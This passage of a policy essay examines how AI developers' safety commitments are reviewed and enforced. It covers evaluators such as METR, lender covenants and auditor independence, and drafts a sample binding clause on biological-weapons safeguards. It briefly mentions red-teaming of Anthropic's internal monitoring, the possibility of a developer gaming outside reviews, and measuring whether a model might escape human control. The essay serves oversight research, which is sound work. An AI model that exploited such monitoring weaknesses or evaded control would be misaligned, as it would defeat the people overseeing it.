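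OpenAI's history suggests some caution about relying on formal powers. In November 2023 the directors of its charity removed Sam Altman as chief executive, as they were entitled to do. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and investors pressed for his return. He was back within five days, and all but one of the directors who had voted him out left the board. The Foundation now has the backing of agreements with two attorneys general, which the 2023 board lacked, but a safety committee that halted a valuable model might still face staff, investors and customers opposing it together.

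### Compliance reviews and staff reports

Anthropic promises to have a third party check about once a year whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer looks at "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it would notice a missing risk report but not an inaccurate one.

Employees are better placed to notice a mistake. At least 200 of them see each risk report without redactions. Until July, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to see the full reports, but the company decided that some of the material had become too sensitive. Employees can report a suspected violation anonymously and choose among recipients who include an executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company promises to investigate promptly, protect the person from retaliation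 and update the board every quarter. If it confirms a serious safety risk, it must tell the board and "may" tell the public.

Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign such agreements or risk losing shares they had already earned. A reporting channel does little good if people think they could lose most of their savings by using it. Even with good protection, a report that delays a release could cost employees money, because many own shares in the developer.

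### When an outside review is compulsory

Anthropic must get a full external review of a risk report only if the report both covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model counts as highly capable if the company concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated research. Significant redaction means that a reader of the public version couldn't tell whether to agree with the report. The Trust can request a review at other times.

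The review duty is narrow because it depends on a conclusion about a particular model. Anthropic did not attribute the November 2026 threshold finding to any particular model, so it could argue that the duty still hasn't begun. The next report is due by about February 2027.

If the duty applies, its terms are good. Reviewers see everything except what Anthropic has a legal reason to withhold, and they cannot have a financial interest in the company. They publish their disagreements and their opinion of the redactions.

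In practice, Anthropic has gone further than its rule requires. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports in October 2025 and March 2026, and then the one from August. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, though it had doubts about whether the models had crossed the threshold.

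That review was valuable because the public and private versions of the August report differed. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that Anthropic publicly put the speedup below a factor of 2, but added in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR published its review on November 5, and Anthropic disclosed five days later that it had met the threshold. The timing doesn't prove that the review caused the disclosure, but the company would have found it awkward to keep its August wording after the review came out.

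### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with roughly an employee's access. Amodei committed Anthropic to this arrangement in September 2026, without waiting for rivals. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes him calling it "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments" and comparing it to the government supervisors who sit inside large banks.

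Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun work on these terms. According to Сизов's Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), the six researchers got company laptops, desks and about the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories set beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

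METR's first big report from inside the company shows that this access can produce a lot of information, though little of it may reach the public. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, who held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them.

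However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. For this report, it had the right to redact any non-public information, which covers much more than the categories announced in October. METR had started the work two months before that announcement, which may explain the difference. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four developers, had almost no redactions that mattered to its conclusions.

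The public therefore has METR's judgment and a list of what is missing, but can't check the reasoning. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that this is a poor basis for safety standards, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might escape human control, and companies don't yet make claims precise enough to verify. An evaluator can easily confirm that a developer waited 14 days, but whether its safeguards are adequate is partly a matter of opinion, so other experts need to see the evidence too.

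On November 16, OpenAI signed up METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as evaluators. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice but thinks the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged in September. Apollo's team of six has four months. It can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although it may say that OpenAI declined to confirm it.

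### How lenders watch a borrower

Banks have a well-tested way of handling promises that may need to change. A loan agreement usually includes covenants, or promises about how the borrower will run its business, such as keeping debt below four times annual earnings. The borrower sends the lenders its accounts every quarter, with a certificate from its finance chief. If the ratio reaches 4.3, the borrower is in default even if it has never missed a payment. The lenders can then demand repayment, charge more or waive the breach.

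A borrower can't waive a promise it made in a loan agreement. When several banks share a loan, those holding more than half of it usually have to agree to a change, and every affected lender typically has to agree to a new interest rate or repayment date. Borrowers still get changes often, but they have to persuade lenders whose money is at risk. The economists Michael Roberts and Amir Sufi found that American public companies and their lenders renegotiated over 90% of long-term loan agreements before they were due to end.

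A developer could copy this by reserving the right to tighten its policy on its own but requiring an outsider's consent to loosen it. Customers would be a poor choice for the lender's role, because most of them want the newest model quickly and lose nothing if a stranger gets hurt. Anthropic's Trust, a state attorney general or an evaluator with a fixed term would have less reason to agree too easily.

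As investors competed to lend to heavily indebted American companies in the 2010s, most large loans to them stopped including regular covenant tests, because borrowers with plenty of offers could refuse to be monitored. Evaluators who compete for access to a few developers are in a similarly weak position, and those who ask for the least may get access first.

### Whether a company that pays its checkers marks its own work

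Critics distrust an evaluator that the developer chose and can dismiss. The clearest case is Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Stanciuc notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic conceded in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

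There is good evidence that auditors report more accurately when the companies they check don't choose or pay them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just under the legal limit. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment that randomly assigned auditors to some factories instead. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much of the improvement came from the central funding alone.

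METR is harder for the critics to fault because it takes no payment for these assessments and has disagreed with Anthropic in public. But its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that companies supply free access and tokens (the units in which developers meter use of a model). Gyges argues that money isn't the only problem. Some METR staff have close friends at AI companies, the team is small, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. A bank, by contrast, can't tell a government supervisor to leave, and the supervisor can order the bank to stop an activity.

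An outsider who can publish a disagreement makes it riskier for a company to issue a misleading statement, especially if its shareholders might sue, so Gyges goes too far in concluding that METR can't be a meaningful check at all. But the evaluators do depend on the developer's honesty. After reviewing Anthropic's 2025 pilot report, METR wrote that its practices "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review". More access since then should have made such gaming harder. METR says one of its employees found several new weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring while spending three weeks attacking it.

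A developer can deal with part of the objection in the evaluator's contract. The developer could guarantee access for two years, so that an unwelcome finding in the first month doesn't end the work. It could also allow the evaluator to say publicly if it loses access early. Finally, the developer could pay into a fund that several developers share and none controls. A change of government wouldn't affect any of these terms unless officials classified the material the evaluator needed to see.

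The contract should also specify what happens after a bad finding. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on developers' decisions. A developer could agree that if the evaluator reports a missing safeguard, the company won't release the model until the safeguard is in place or the board has published its reasons for going ahead.

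## A sample commitment tested against four policy shifts

A developer can combine the better clauses from scaling policies, contracts and loan agreements in one short promise. In the example below, the developer promises not to release a model above a stated biological-weapons capability without specified safeguards. No company has adopted this promise, its numbers are invented, and a lawyer would have to adapt it to local law. "The Evaluator" is a named outside organization, Annex A describes the tests, and Annex B lists the safeguards.

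### The sample text

1. Trigger. This promise covers every model the developer trains, unless the model scores below the cutoff on the short test in Annex A or passes the full trial. A model passes the trial if the Evaluator finds, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 20% of novices using it could complete a set of harmless tasks as difficult as making a known biological weapon.
2. Duty. The developer and the companies it controls will not release a covered model, or give any customer access to it, unless every safeguard in Annex B is working.
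3. Standard. The full text of Annex B, dated January 1, 2027, is part of this promise and stays in force if the laws or documents behind it change. The developer may replace a safeguard if the Evaluator confirms that the new one is at least as strong.
4. Stricter rule. Where current law requires more than Annex B, the developer will follow the law on that point. Where it requires less, the developer will follow Annex B. If the law in one place forbids a safeguard, the developer will not offer the model there. "Law" means a statute, regulation, binding order or judgment in force wherever the developer offers the model.
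5. Release. The developer may suspend a safeguard in Part 2 of Annex B if the Evaluator confirms that another company has offered a comparable model without it for 90 days, and that suspending it would not significantly raise the overall risk. The developer will publish the evidence 30 days beforehand, and will restore the safeguard when these conditions end. It may not use this clause to suspend a safeguard in Part 1.
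6. Contrary orders. If a government orders the developer to break this promise, the developer will comply only as far as the law compels it. A request, a public statement or a threat to cancel a contract is not an order. Where lawful, the developer will tell the Evaluator and its customers within two business days. It will challenge the order if it has reasonable grounds, and restore the safeguard when the order ends.
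7. Amendments. The developer may strengthen this promise at any time. It may weaken it only with the Evaluator's written approval, and only 90 days after publishing the change and its reasons. The weaker version will not apply to models that have already finished training.
8. Enforcement. The Evaluator may sue to enforce this promise and may ask a court to stop a release. The developer will pay $6 million into an independent biosecurity fund for each week it offers a covered model without a required safeguard. Nobody may remove these rights without the Evaluator's consent.
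9. Fallback. If a court strikes down one clause, the others continue. If it strikes down a safeguard, the developer will hold the model back until the Evaluator approves a lawful replacement.
10. Review and expiry. The developer and the Evaluator will review both annexes every January. The promise covers models first released before January 1, 2030, for as long as the developer offers them. No new law ends it sooner.

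### The trigger and the annex

The trigger draws on OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May to explain how the company meets its legal duties in California and Europe. The framework's second tier covers models that give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Fixing the year is useful because it prevents OpenAI from arguing that its model adds little to what rivals' newer models already offer.

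But the tier doesn't specify how many novices must succeed. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raised the same problem with OpenAI's voluntary policy, which left it unclear whether a model had to enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. The sample commitment sets a number. It also measures novices' success directly, so rivals' models don't affect the result.

The commitment also puts the burden of proof on the developer, because an ambiguous trial leaves the safeguards in place. Suppose 50 novices try the tasks and 7 succeed, which is 14%. If the true rate were 20%, a result that low would still occur about 19% of the time, so the trial hasn't ruled out 20% and the model needs its safeguards. With 5 successes, that chance falls just below 5% and the model is exempt. The 20% threshold is arbitrary, and a model that helped 10% of novices could be disastrous if enough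 of them tried.

The duty to hold a model back until its safeguards are in place comes from version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2025. In October 2024, Anthropic published much of what Annex B would need, though only as "non-binding descriptions" of its plans. Part 1 of the annex could include real-time filters on requests and answers, and a rule that more than one person must approve access to the model's weights. Part 2 could include slower checks of past conversations and a procedure for fixing newly discovered ways around the filters.

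A fixed list of controls can become outdated. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls such lists "overly rigid" for future models but promises to keep "equally or more robust" protections against known biological and chemical weapons. Williams and Freund note that this promise applies whatever competitors do, which makes it the commitment now in force that most resembles the sample. Anthropic itself decides whether a new measure is as robust as the old one, whereas clause 3 of the sample gives that decision to the Evaluator.

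The annex also needs to define what counts as a pass. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says OpenAI's safeguards against misuse are heading in good directions but leave it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". Annex B could, for example, pass the filters only if outside testers attack them for 1,000 hours without finding a general way around them.

### Deciding which official acts count as law

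Energy lawyers have long had to define "law" in contracts that last for decades. A change-in-law clause specifies who bears the cost when the law changes after signing. The World Bank's *Change of Law* sets out the main choices, including the date from which changes count, which official acts qualify, who pays and who settles disputes.

Companies have lost money by using standard wording without thinking about these choices. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Managing Tariff Risk in Energy Equipment Supply Contracts* (2026) reports that many suppliers of solar equipment had agreed to prices that included all duties, "whether existing, increased, or new". When the United States imposed heavy duties on Chinese solar cells in 2012, those suppliers had to absorb the cost. They quickly rewrote their templates so that prices included only the duties in force at signing.

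Indian courts have had to decide how formal an official act must be to count as a change in law. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that circulars from the state-owned Coal India and Indian Railways do count (Mukerjee and Kant, 2023, *Supreme Court Finally Settles Issues Related to 'Change in Law' Provisions*). In 2025 it refused to count a press release about benefits for large power projects, which it considered merely an administrative announcement (LiveLaw, *Govt Press Releases Not "Change in Law" In PPA*). Pinsent Masons' *Ruling redefines 'change in law' for foreign businesses in India* reports experts' advice to rely only on formally published laws and policies. Judgments can also count. In the Supreme Court of India's *West Bengal State Electricity Distribution Co. Ltd. versus Adhunik Power* (2026), a generator kept its compensation after losing a coal supply to a court ruling and a later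 statute.

Change-in-law clauses are less certain to cover executive orders. Davis Wright Tremaine finds that American clauses are usually broad and may include them. Yet after Trump restricted foreign power equipment in 2026, Mayer Brown's *New Restrictions on Foreign-Sourced Power Equipment* (2026) still listed how these clauses apply to the order as an issue to resolve. Clean Energy Counsel's *Bulk-Power System Executive Order* notes that a similar order lasted only from May 2020 to April 2021. A duty tied to that earlier order would have ended with it, and would not have returned in 2026 unless the commitment included a term to revive it.

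Clauses 4 and 6 therefore include binding orders and judgments but exclude public statements. If a developer treated an announcement like Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic as law, it would give up its promise too early.

The rule that the stricter standard applies comes from development lending. Under the World Bank Group's environmental guidelines, companies are supposed to meet the guidelines or national law, whichever is stricter. Companies can argue for a looser standard in a particular project, but the sample commitment doesn't include that exception.

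### Rivals and contrary orders

Clause 5 adapts the release clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The sample replaces OpenAI's moving minimum with a fixed one, Part 1 of the annex, and has an outsider confirm the facts. OpenAI's own version may soon change, since Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI was still applying the framework on September 1, according to its *Path to Astra*.

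The first of Clause 6's two models is the European Commission's 2021 standard contract for sending personal data abroad. A company that receives the data must report government demands for the data when the law allows, challenge a demand if it has reasonable grounds, and hand over as little as the law permits. The weakness is that the company judges whether its grounds are reasonable, and a secrecy order can stop it from telling anyone.

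The second model is the force majeure clause, which excuses a party when events beyond its control prevent it from meeting its obligations. The World Bank's *Guidance on PPP Contractual Provisions* (2019), which covers contracts between governments and private operators, advises excusing a company only to the extent that the event directly causes its failure to perform. The company usually also has to limit the event's effects. Under clause 6, an order to remove a filter for one agency would not excuse removing it for anyone else.

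### Giving an outsider the right to sue

A contract can give rights to someone who didn't sign it, but courts want clear evidence that the parties meant to. In *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974), three companies had taken federal money and promised to train and hire unemployed residents of East Los Angeles. Residents sued when the companies didn't provide the jobs. California's Supreme Court ruled that the residents couldn't enforce the contracts, because the government had not clearly intended to give them that right. People at risk from a biological weapon would face the same problem if they tried to enforce an AI developer's contractual commitment.

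English law is more generous to outsiders. Under a 1999 statute, an outsider can enforce a term if the contract expressly allows it or if the term is meant to benefit that person, but lawyers often add a sentence excluding the statute. In both countries, the parties may also be able to change the contract before the outsider has relied on it or agreed to it, so clause 8 requires the Evaluator's consent.

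It is safer for the Evaluator to sign its own agreement with the developer. American courts generally enforce a promise only if the promisor gets something in return, and the Evaluator could provide that by agreeing to carry out the tests.

The weekly payment is modeled on the one in BMW's contract with California, but it is easier to challenge in court. Courts may reject an agreed sum as a penalty if it isn't a reasonable estimate of the loss, and the Evaluator loses nothing when the developer skips a safeguard. BMW's contract linked the payment to the price of offsetting the company's pollution. A developer could link its payment to the cost of extra defenses against disease, though that estimate would be much rougher. Because money can't undo an attack, the right to ask for a court order matters more than the payment.

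Clause 7 combines the outside consent used in bank loans with a waiting period.

### If a court strikes down one clause

Most commercial contracts include a severability clause, which keeps the rest of the contract in force if a court strikes down one part. Courts usually enforce the clause unless the part struck down was central to the deal or too much of the contract is defective. In *Armendariz v. Foundation Health* (2000), California's Supreme Court refused to enforce the rest of an employer's arbitration agreement because it had several unfair terms and the court would have had to rewrite it.

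The usual severability wording, which keeps the rest of an agreement in force when one clause is struck down, can undermine a safety commitment. Suppose one clause lets a customer use a model and another requires a filter. If a court removes only the filter clause, the customer keeps the model without the filter. Clause 9 prevents this by making permission to release the model depend on the safeguard.

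The sample commitment's expiry date also follows BMW's contract, which covered a fixed set of model years. Its yearly review follows OpenAI's legal framework, which the company promises to assess at least every 12 months. Unlike the 2023 White House pledge, the sample doesn't end when a law on the same subject appears.

### Relaxation

Suppose that in 2028 Congress overrides the state AI laws without replacing them, and a rival stops checking past conversations for signs of weapon-making. The developer must keep every safeguard, but after the rival has offered its model for 90 days, the developer can ask the Evaluator for permission to suspend the same check. It must then publish the evidence and wait another 30 days before suspending the check. It can't drop its filters or its protection of the weights. If it drops either, the Evaluator and any customer whose contract contains the promise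 can sue.

The earlier invented example shows whether this would be enough. After a relaxation, keeping the promise cost $130 million and breaking it cost $70 million. Suppose the missing safeguard would take 13 weeks to build. A developer that released the model immediately would owe $78 million under clause 8. If the Evaluator had an 80% chance of winning, the expected cost of breaking the promise would rise by about $62 million to $132 million, and the developer would just barely keep it. At a 70% chance, the total would be about $125 million, and the developer would break the promise.

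The result therefore depends on the Evaluator having enough money and independence to bring a case. The text also covers only release, so a developer could use the model inside the company without the safeguards, and an employee could misuse it there.

### Tightening

If a new law requires a longer test, the developer runs it. If the Commerce Department orders a model off the market, the developer can withdraw it without breaking the promise. The Evaluator has no grounds for complaint, though customers may object to losing the service.

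The draft works less well if the new rule interferes with its checks. An export order might bar foreign nationals, including some of the Evaluator's staff, from seeing the model. Without a confirmed result, the model would remain covered, and the developer might have to apply safeguards the model doesn't need. A privacy law could also forbid the developer from keeping the conversations that Annex B requires it to check. Clause 4 would then force the developer to leave the market where that law applies unless the Evaluator approved another method.

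### Contrary demand

*Anthropic's 'Supply Chain' Designation* (Manes, 2026) argues that AI companies should expect government pressure, and that the pressing question is how prepared they are for it. Suppose the Pentagon wants a covered model without its biological filters so it can research defenses against disease.

The developer can avoid some of this conflict beforehand. Anthropic already lets certain trusted users bypass its filters. Annex B could allow the same for named researchers at approved laboratories, as long as the developer logs their work and the Evaluator approves the conditions. A legitimate defensive project could then go ahead without anyone having to negotiate an exception during a crisis.

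If the Pentagon wants more than this and threatens to cancel its contracts, clause 6 requires the developer to refuse. The Evaluator could sue if the developer gave in. In the invented example, refusing costs $250 million and giving in costs $110 million. With the payment to the fund, giving in costs about $172 million, which is still far less than refusing. A larger payment could close the gap, but a court would be more likely to reject it as a penalty.

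If the government instead issues an order under the Defense Production Act, the developer must tell the Evaluator if the law allows, challenge the order if it has reasonable grounds, and obey it only for the buyer it covers. A customer or the Evaluator could argue that the developer gave up too easily. They would probably lose if the order was valid, because a court can't penalize a company for obeying it. If the order was secret, they might never learn of it.

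The draft doesn't protect the developer from retaliation either. The Pentagon may object more to a promise that an outsider can enforce than it did to Anthropic's limits, because the developer could no longer agree to drop the promise on its own.

### Conflict of jurisdictions

When one government requires a safeguard and another considers it unnecessary, the developer can keep the safeguard everywhere. Conflicts are harder to resolve when one government forbids what another requires. Suppose European regulators demand detailed test results before a covered model goes on sale, and an American order bars the developer from sharing them abroad. The developer would have to keep the model out of Europe while it challenged the order. European customers could object, and so could the European Commission if the model was already on sale there.

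Those customers might also have a claim for damages. Power companies in India had agreed to sell electricity at set prices using imported coal before a change in Indonesian law made the coal more expensive. SCC Online's *Change in Indonesian Law is not a force majeure event* (2017) reports that the Supreme Court gave the companies no relief. A developer that promises uninterrupted service should therefore say that foreign law can excuse an interruption. Clause 4 covers the law of every place where the developer offers the model.

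A developer may have a separate company in each place. OpenAI's American company is responsible for its duties under California law, and OpenAI Ireland for those in Europe. Clause 2 covers all the companies a developer controls, so one of them couldn't release a model that another had promised to hold back. But the draft doesn't help if the developer has published a model's weights, because it can't withdraw copies that people have downloaded. It also doesn't help if one government compels a sale and another forbids it, unless the developer can offer a different version in each place.

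### Where each clause belongs

| Clause | Scaling policy | Customer contract | Public pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger, duty and annexes | Full text | The dated text, attached | One sentence, with a link to the policy |
| Stricter rule | Yes | Yes, with the definition of law | No |
| Release clause | Yes | A duty to warn the customer | No |
| Contrary orders | Yes | Yes, with a right to cancel | A promise to disclose orders where lawful |
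| Amendments | Yes | No weakening during the contract without consent | A promise to publish changes beforehand |
| Enforcement | The Evaluator's name and powers | The Evaluator's right to sue and the customer's own remedy | The date of the next outside report |
| Fallback | The rule about holding the model back | Full text | No |
| Review and expiry | Full text | The contract's own end date | A fixed end date |

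Developers should keep the release clause out of a joint pledge, because rivals that agree on when to drop a safeguard risk an antitrust case, but each can write its own. The right to sue must be set out in a signed agreement with the Evaluator, since a policy on a website may not be a contract. A large developer should also put the trigger and the duty in the framework that California law requires it to publish, so that the attorney general can enforce them.

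When linked contracts have different terms, one may lack a protection that another provides. Orrick's *Executive Order Restricts U.S. Imports of Certain Bulk-Power System Equipment* (2026) suggests that energy developers seek relief from suppliers when the law changes, because their power sales contracts rarely give them relief on costs. Many AI customers reach a model through a cloud company. If only the developer's contract with the cloud company contains the safeguards, the final customer may have no right to them. Anthropic already has its Responsible Scaling Officer review major contracts for consistency with its policy, and a similar review could catch safeguards missing from customer contracts.

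### What a small developer could afford

Much of the sample commitment costs little until a policy shift tests it. A small developer can fix a date, apply the stricter rule, publish changes 90 days ahead and choose an expiry date for little more than the cost of a lawyer's time. It can also promise to disclose orders that conflict with the commitment. Promising to challenge those orders is riskier, because a lawsuit against the federal government could cost more than the company has. The developer could limit that promise to cases where it finds free legal help or a trade association willing to join the lawsuit.

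The trial and the safeguards are the main expenses. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% to its computing needs. At that rate, a company that spends $5 million a year on computing would pay another $1 million for a similar system. OpenAI added its monitoring because of concerns about hacking, so monitoring for biological weapons might cost less.

A small developer could skip the trial and treat any model above the short test's cutoff as covered. It would sometimes add safeguards to a harmless model, but it wouldn't have to recruit 50 novices. It could also license filters from a larger company and share an evaluator with other small firms. A payment of $6 million a week would bankrupt many of them, so it could promise a share of its revenue instead. If it still couldn't afford the safeguards, it could keep the promise by not releasing the model.
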